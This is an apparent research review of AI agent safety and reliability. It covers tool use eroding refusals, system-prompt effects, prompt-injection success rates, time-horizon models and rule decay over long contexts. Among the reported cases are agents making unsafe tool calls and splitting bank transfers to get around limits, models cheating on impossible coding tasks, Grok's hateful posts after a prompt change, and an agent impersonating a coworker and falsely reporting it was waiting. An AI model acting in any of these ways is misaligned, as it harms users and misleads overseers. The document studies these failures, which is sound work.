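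Once models had tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, even without added pressure. Larger models were not necessarily safer, as Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 23%, more than twice that of Command R. Command R's rate was low mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

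A refusal in chat still helps predict whether a model will avoid unsafe tool calls, but it is far from a guarantee. The published totals imply that the five models' rates of unsafe calls were 4 to 25 percentage points lower on requests they had refused in chat than on those they hadn't. Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused and about 48% of the others. For Qwen, the figures are 52% and about 62%.

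Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in two older open models. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums. A model refused to move $2,000 when asked in chat, but made two transfers of $1,000 when given tools. Splitting payments this way would also get around the shop's $50 cap on each payment. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in up to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was presented. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral 7B broke the rules in text in 2% to 18% of cases for three of the five kinds of request.

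Tools may not be the only cause of these gaps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be reacting to the wording of their prompts, since the chat versions never mention tools and the others name specific ones. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of wording and tools by changing the setting in steps. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, first in plain chat and then with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. Next they made the tools visible but asked for a reply in ordinary English. Finally, they told the model to act. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

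| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in English | Tools and an order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
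| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |

The agent-style prompt had little effect on refusals by itself. Visible tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points compared with chat, even though the instructions asked for an answer in English. Adding an order to act brought the total drop to between 16 and 84 points, depending heavily on the model. Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly identical refusal rates in chat, but with tools and an order to act, one refused two-thirds of harmful requests and the other a tenth.

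Part of the difference between the chat and tool versions could come from the scoring, because another language model judged the chat replies while a program checked the tool versions for particular tool calls. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before acting might do better.

### Why recognizing harm is not enough

Evidence from models' internals mostly weighs against the obvious explanation that using tools keeps a model from detecting that a request is harmful.

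As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network represents it as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues took the average point for harmful chat requests, *μ*ₕ, and for benign ones, *μ*ᵦ. The *refusal direction* runs from one to the other:

*r* = (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ᵦ) / ‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ᵦ‖

The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that removing this direction from a chat model suppressed refusals and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. The refusal activation of a new prompt with representation *x* is the dot product *x* · *r*, which measures how far the prompt lies along the direction *r*.

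In four of the five models, all but Llama, the activation dropped when tools were present. In all five, a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time.

The weaker signal seems to be only part of the cause, because restoring it did not eliminate unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues reset the activation in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. This removed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 34% of Command R's, 24% of Qwen's, 20% of Mistral's and 13% of Llama's. Most of the improvement came from models making no call. When they still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than whether the call is safe.

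The repair may have been partial because refusal also depends on other directions, other layers, or words elsewhere in the prompt, none of which the experiment restored. The name "refusal direction" may also be an overstatement, since removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, not fewer. Llama's result is hard to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 61% in this experiment but 29% in the main comparison.

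Rodríguez and colleagues looked directly for a harm signal and found that it persists when models have tools. A direction learned from chat prompts still ranked a harmful tool prompt above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. In chat, most models refused nearly all harmful requests, even those with a weak harm signal, but with tools they tended to refuse only when the signal was strong. The difference in refusals was therefore largest for requests that looked mild. The researchers could not determine which stage of training produces this difference.

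*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why the mild-looking requests are a problem. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever reads them, so a model can learn to recognize and refuse requests for them, but the harm in an action depends on whether the user had the authority to order it. For example, a tool call that pays a customer $40 looks the same whether or not the shop owes the money. In one case the paper describes, a model trained to resist malicious instructions deleted a user's account when the instruction was presented as a routine software test, while the original model, without that training, refused. The paper's argument explains failures on innocent-looking requests better than failures on the GAP benchmark, where many users openly asked the agent to ignore the rules.

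### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests use no tools and only describe a situation. For example, a prompt in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to such prompts can't establish how an agent will behave. Relying on them means assuming that the answers carry over to the same model inside a harness, and that behavior in some situations carries over to others. They mainly dispute the first assumption.

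A test might ask whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced, give all the relevant facts in a few sentences, and offer a yes or no answer. A real agent would have to notice a cheerful email about a software upgrade among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it wanted to copy itself. It could also combine many small actions, each harmless on its own, and adjust its plan as results came in. Its reasoning might differ too, because the harness would prompt it to plan and give it a memory.

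These differences make it risky to assume that questionnaire answers carry over to agents, but they don't prove that the answers are uninformative. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open, and some of the evidence they cite concerns ability, such as how many more puzzles a model solves with a harness. They also suspect that safety training on chat carries over poorly to agents. The matched experiments with tools support their argument more directly, although those experiments measured refusals rather than answers to hypothetical questions. A questionnaire could still be useful if someone showed that models with better scores also behave better as agents in several harnesses.

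### How far a system prompt can help

Adding a safety paragraph to the system prompt is the easiest remedy, but its effect varied widely between models in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Among requests that the models had refused in chat, it cut the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, from 63% to 39% in Qwen, and from 8% to 4% in Command R, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. A prompt that encouraged tool use nearly doubled Mistral's rate, to 49%, yet Qwen, Gemma and Llama had slightly lower rates with it than with the neutral prompt. Each rate is based on fewer than 130 requests, so the small differences may be due to chance.

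System prompts also affect how the leading commercial models behave. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's chat app, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface with no system prompt. It found that those instructions also helped Claude Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the app's system prompt, and planned to fix it in training later. Updating a prompt is quick, but companies that build their own products on the model don't automatically get the new instructions. Sensitivity to the system prompt is also a risk. Claude Sonnet 5 was safer than its predecessor on most measures, but Anthropic found it slightly more willing to go along with a harmful system prompt.

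Telling a model not to cheat can reduce cheating without eliminating it. Anthropic gave models programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any apparent success meant the model had cheated. According to *Claude Code*, hugobowne's digest of the results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same instruction lowered the rate from 45.0% to 37.5%.

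Real system prompts are also much messier than those in the experiments. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyzed four community collections of system prompts and found mostly instructions about tools, formatting and files, with a smaller share about safety. The leaked prompts for five Anthropic releases were five to eight times as long as the published ones. If the leaks are genuine, a tester who copies the published prompt is testing a different configuration from the one in use. It is unclear whether a safety paragraph that works in a short prompt has the same effect in the middle of a very long one.

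In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler for 16 hours, until the company disabled it. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler". According to a statement from xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored outdated instructions to Grok's system prompt.

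xAI ran experiments on the instructions and blamed three passages. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech. None of them mentions extremism, and a colleague reviewing the change could easily have taken it for a matter of style.

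This is xAI's own account, and the company had a reason to prefer it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. But behavior depends on both, and the same lines might have affected another model much less. Within days xAI was adjusting prompts again, because Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, had been searching for what Musk or the company thought. Willison (2025) found that the fix included a new line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

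### Urgency, politeness and old notes

The wording of a user's request can also change what a model does with tools. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 harmful requests in Korean and phrased each in six ways: plainly, politely, indirectly, on a superior's orders, urgently, or with an offer to take responsibility. Three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) produced no unsafe replies without tools. With tools, urgent requests caused the most violations in all three models, at 6%, 10% and 15% of runs respectively, compared with 0%, 2% and 5% for plain requests.

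It isn't clear that urgency was the cause. The urgent version also told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, and the information the agent received about its environment included a label naming the type of request. Kim repeated the test without the instruction about checks and with neutral openings of similar length. Urgent requests still produced 2 to 5 points more violations in each model, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

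Phrasing had a much larger effect on harmless tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model completed 12% of them when the request was plain and 94% when the user offered to take responsibility. Its perfect record on plainly worded harmful requests may therefore partly reflect how little it did when asked plainly.

Testing several phrasings also uncovered more failures. In the follow-up test, the 32-billion-parameter model committed a violation on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks when the request came from someone in authority, and on 21 when Kim counted violations under any of the four phrasings. Some of the nine additional failures may have come from the extra runs rather than the new wording, because four phrasings gave the model four times as many chances to fail.

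Pressure can also come from an agent's own notes about an earlier job. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's remark that the agent "should prioritize speed here" led it to save a note, and the researchers then gave it new work. With such notes, GPT-5.6 took unsafe actions more often in all four comparisons (from 18% to 30% in one and from 7% to 29% in another). A full transcript of the earlier session had almost no effect, probably because the notes had lost context that the transcript kept. Only 22% of the notes recorded that speed was a priority for that particular task. If the shop's manager tells its agent to hurry through Monday's backlog, the agent might still be skipping checks on Thursday.

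### How newer commercial models compare

The clearest experiments on tools used open models, several of them small or old, and results for commercial models are less consistent. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 scenarios each. An agent refused in words but acted anyway in only one of the 1,600 runs without a guardrail. GPT-5.2 did so in 21% of runs with the neutral prompt in the GAP benchmark, so improvements in models alone can't explain the low rate. The two projects used different scenarios, and *RAIL Guard* required the refusal and the tool call to happen at the same time, so the measured rate of these mismatches appears to depend heavily on the test.

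The agents still made unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs, but usually without objecting first. GPT-5.3 made them in 16.8% of runs, twice the rate of GPT-5.2, although its written answers had failed the researchers' quality check less often (9.4% against 17.0%). Verma and colleagues conclude that improvements in text don't carry over to actions. Their comparison is rough, because the check combined eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity, and GPT-5.2 had too few valid answers in two of the six subject areas. The researchers also had an interest in finding unsafe calls, because the paper presents their own guardrail software.

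The kind of tool also matters. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

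Even the success rate over that long series of attempts would have been hard to forecast from the first one. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 79% by about the eighth try and near certainty long before the 200th. The actual figure suggests that some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost any number of attempts, so the average success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate over many.

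## Why do longer tasks make outcomes harder to predict?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, so its success rate falls. The outcome gets harder to predict as the chance of success drops from near certainty to 50%, then easier again as failure becomes nearly certain.

The simplest model treats a run as *T* independent steps. The agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the run, so the run succeeds with probability *pᵀ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step run 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time. The kettle job has about 4,000 steps, and even the second agent would complete it only about 2% of the time. To complete 90% of such jobs, an agent would have to average no more than one mistake in about 38,000 steps.

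Rare harmful acts add up in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of sending money to the wrong account at each step. The chance of at least one such payment is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, over 1,000 steps, and about 4% over the 4,000 steps of the kettle job. The agent is about a thousand times more likely to cause this harm in a 1,000-step run than in a single reply, even though it is no more careless at any single step.

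### When failure is the safe forecast

The best possible forecast of whether a run will succeed has an expected Brier score of *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the run's true chance of success. The score is highest, at 0.25, when *P* is 50%, so these runs are the hardest to predict. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time has a 90% chance of finishing a 10-step run, a 50% chance at 69 steps, and less than a 1% chance at 500. The expected Brier scores are about 0.09, 0.25 and 0.007, so the 500-step run is the easiest of the three to predict.

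Someone can predict that a run will fail without being able to predict how. The shop's manager could be confident that this agent would fail at a 500-step job and still not know whether it would stop early, pay the wrong people or report that everything had gone well.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Steps are awkward to compare across tasks, because one agent might write a file in a single step and another in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by how long a human would need instead. His model assumes a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human work. Success then declines exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does:

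*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*, which is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

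METR published its latest time horizons on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the best model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes. If "about a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model puts the 80% horizon at about 13 hours and the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes.

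These numbers are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is that wide because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to challenge the model. The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

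Time horizons at high success rates are even harder to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. Even the 80% horizon depends on an agent's results at all task lengths, since METR fits a single two-parameter curve to them. An agent that improves on very long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

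### Where the data depart from the model

The half-life model predicts somewhat too much success on short tasks and too little on long ones. It implies that an AI's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

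Gus Hamilton then fitted a *Weibull* curve, whose extra parameter *k* sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton got *k* values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

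| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The choice of curve matters most for the short, reliable work that a shop would want to delegate first. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that the data are not enough to determine which curve is right, and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

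One reason success might fall more slowly than *pᵀ* suggests is that mistakes cluster. Suppose an agent averages one mistake per 100-step run. If the mistakes are independent, about 37% of runs will have none. If the same number of mistakes come in bursts of five, because one misunderstanding spoils several steps, about 82% of runs will have none.

Agents can also repair their mistakes, so only unrepaired mistakes should lower *p*, the per-step success rate. An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them has an effective *p* of 0.999, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A small change in the ability to recover can therefore matter as much as a large change in accuracy.

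Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this alone can make the hazard seem to fall. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on any given task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it fails 28% of the time. On ten-hour tasks, almost all its successes are on the easier kind, so making the tasks an hour longer reduces the number of successes by only 7%. The hazard therefore seems to have dropped by three-quarters.

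GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows only the length of these tasks can do little better than predict a 50% chance of success on each, for a Brier score of 0.25. Knowing which group each task belongs to would improve the score to about 0.08, if GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed group. Much of the apparent randomness at the 50% horizon therefore comes from not knowing enough about the task, and a few trial runs would remove that part.

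The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

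### Do steps get harder inside a longer task?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve alone can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. The curves that Hamilton and METR fitted are compatible with a rising hazard if tasks vary enough in difficulty.

Repeated runs can show whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. The chance that both runs succeed on tasks of length *t* should then equal the chance that a single run succeeds at length 2*t*. For other values of *k*, the matching length is 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. With four runs the factor is 4^(1/*k*), so under a constant hazard all four should succeed half the time at a quarter of the single-run 50% horizon.

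In METR's data, it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. That implies a *k* of about 1.6, so on this reading the hazard rises as an agent works through a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits seemed to show. Another finding that Zhao reports also points to strong agreement between runs. All the runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

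But the rising hazard depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there, and METR's data can't be used to check this. Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could grade every step. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in the short and long versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data that the longer version needed in its prompt.

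If this also happens in real work, multiplying one step's accuracy, *p*, by itself *T* times gives too high an estimate, because *p* falls as *T* rises. A shop that tested its agent on single refunds would overestimate its accuracy on the same refunds inside a week-long job. The size of the drop probably depends on the model and the task, and results from two models on one artificial task can't provide a general correction. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs as an open question.

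### The steps a task needs and the steps a run takes

A forecast based on *pᵀ* also needs a value for *T*, and the number of steps a task requires can differ greatly from the number an agent takes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an agent spends 50 actions failing at one simple part of the task.

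*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls these two lengths the *required* and *realized* horizons, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The required horizon is a better guide to difficulty, but the realized horizon determines how many chances the agent has to do harm. If the kettle job took 16,000 steps instead of 4,000, the chance of a payment to the wrong account would rise from 4% to about 15%, assuming the retries were as risky as the other steps.

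The length of a run is also unknown until it ends, and runs tend to be long when something has already gone wrong. A correlation between length and failure in logs of past runs may therefore mean that longer runs cause failures, that failures prolong runs, or both.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so the number of steps would be a poor measure of the damage.

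They also traced where the failure began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The first relevant mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

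The sample contained only failed runs, so it left out any run in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. The figures therefore describe failures and can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. An AI model, Claude, did the tracing, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

The early mistakes are still useful for prediction. A run's success may be close to a coin toss at the start, but fairly clear a fifth of the way through to anyone who checks the agent's beliefs against the evidence. The check should cover the plan as well as the data, because restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have resumed the same bad plan.

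Some failures have nothing to do with an agent's accuracy at each step. Wang, Wen and colleagues found in a larger set of records that 26 of one system's 58 failed runs (45%) ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A forecast based on the model's skill would have missed these failures.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

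Two agents can have the same amount of error and differ in how predictable each mistake is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this with a standard piece of statistics that splits error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose three agents handle many claims for which the right refund is $40.

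| Agent | Refund paid | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always $50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | $30 or $50, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | $40 or $60, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Inconsistent errors make a single case harder to predict than consistent errors do, but they are often easier to detect and budget for. Agent B's next refund is a coin toss, unlike agent A's, which is perfectly predictable. But over 10,000 claims, A overpays by $100,000, while B's total will probably be within $2,000 of the right amount if its mistakes are independent. Running each claim twice would also expose many of B's mistakes but none of A's.

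In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, drawing at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities. For coding, they recorded which checks each attempt passed as a list of ones and zeros, and compared it with a list of all ones.

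When researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence for every model and kind of task. Coding runs with more actions also had higher error-incoherence. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

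Critics objected that models reason longer about harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions, rather than the longer reasoning, may cause the inconsistency. A student who only partly knows a subject will also guess inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing samples of the same question, split at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning.

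This comparison holds the question fixed, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. But it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because the researchers did not choose which samples would be long. A model may reason longer because it is already switching between answers. Some questions might also allow only one plausible short argument but many plausible long ones, so long answers to them would vary more whichever model wrote them.

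Another experiment in the same paper makes it less likely that length itself is the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. When reasoning runs long without a larger budget, the length may be a symptom of trouble, much like the realized horizon of a run that keeps retrying. Length is still useful for monitoring an agent, because the result of a run that is much longer than usual for its task deserves a second look.

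Increasing a model's size seems to improve its accuracy without reliably making its errors more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were less consistent or about the same, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased.

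A second criticism is that error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a model errs. It is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can be high in a model that rarely errs and zero in one that always gives the same wrong answer. It also doesn't measure whether an agent sticks to a plan within a run, which is what people usually mean by coherence over a long task. Agents can get better at completing week-long projects while a growing share of their few remaining errors is random.

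The broadest conclusion, about wrong goals, has the weakest support. A wrong answer to a chemistry question usually reflects missing knowledge, whether or not the model repeats it, and is little evidence of what the model would pursue if it were more capable. The method also needs a known right answer, which the researchers acknowledge makes it hard to apply to hidden or open-ended goals. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues more cautiously call the results "a piece of evidence" and warn that AI may still consistently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained into it.

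Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts. The shop could, for example, calculate a refund five times and average the results before paying. But it can't average payments that have already gone out, and during a long task each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

### More accurate, only slightly more reliable

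The problem would fade as models improved if greater accuracy automatically made agents more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with twelve measures of consistency, robustness, safety, and whether an agent's confidence matches its results. Their revised study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, in one harness per benchmark.

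Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Part of this result follows from how the study measures consistency. The (2*p* − 1)² score is lowest at 50%, so an agent that goes from solving a task 10% of the time to 50% scores as less consistent, although it has become much more useful. If it then reaches 90%, its score returns to what it was at 10%. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score for a while. The inconsistency is still real, because outcomes are hardest to predict on a task that an agent solves half the time.

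Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, consistency either rose or fell steadily from the easiest of GAIA's three levels to the hardest, although one might expect it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. This would make sense if each model's success rates stayed mostly on one side of 50%, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of actions across runs but in a different order, and the amount of tokens and computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. For most models, resource use was less predictable on harder tasks. A company that knows how often its agent succeeds may still be unable to predict how many steps the next task will take.

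Wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench for every model, which is the most relevant safety result for a shop that handles refunds. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But 26 tasks are far too few to estimate how often a rare, expensive mistake happens.

The confidence results are more encouraging. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than earlier models' did, which helps the shop estimate how many claims will go wrong in total. But to decide which claims to send to a clerk, the shop needs the agent to be less confident about the particular claims it gets wrong. Models have generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks, but on GAIA they have not improved noticeably, and some of the newest models are worse at it than their predecessors.

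## Do instructions and goals hold over a long run?

In recent tests, agents have usually kept to their main goal through runs of several hours. They are more likely to stop following the rules about how to pursue the goal than to abandon it. An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle can also do harm, even if its goal hasn't changed.

Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent on Monday to settle the kettle claims and never to email customers' details outside the company. By Thursday, hundreds of thousands of tokens about switches and serial numbers may have followed that message, and it may have less influence on what the agent does. The harness may have replaced the message with a summary that omits the rule. Or the message may still be in full view, but the agent has just got into a locked database after an hour of trying.

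### When the context fills up

At every step, the harness resends the history of the run, which is the model's *context*. The model's attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so every new page of claims can reduce the weight given to Monday's instructions.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well models keep following rules under this competition. In 4,416 trials, 12 models debugged a simulated web application for 5 to 25 turns. On the second turn, each model read a file with eight rules for formatting its replies. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number every time, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. In the main condition, the harness also added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools.

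Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, yet it always included the incident number. Three of the four models with detailed records showed this gap between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials. If the shop checked only for something every reply should include, it could miss that its agent had stopped following the prohibitions.

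The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. For two other models, Gamage replaced the cloud-tool descriptions with neutral ones of roughly the same length, and found that the content of the originals accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. But the comparison included none of the three models with the clear gap, so the cause of their failures is less certain.

These formatting rules are also only stand-ins for the rules a company would care about. Gamage chose them because a program can check them and safety training doesn't cover them. A model may well keep a password secret more reliably than it avoids bullet points. Gamage restored compliance by repeating the rules before the model reached the depth at which it tended to fail.

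An agent can also act on an outdated or incomplete version of a rule even when the current version is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this *state drift*. If the manager lowers the payment cap from $50 to $40 on Wednesday, the agent may go on using $50. A better search of its notes would not help, because the new figure is already in its context.

### Goal drift, and how agents inherit it

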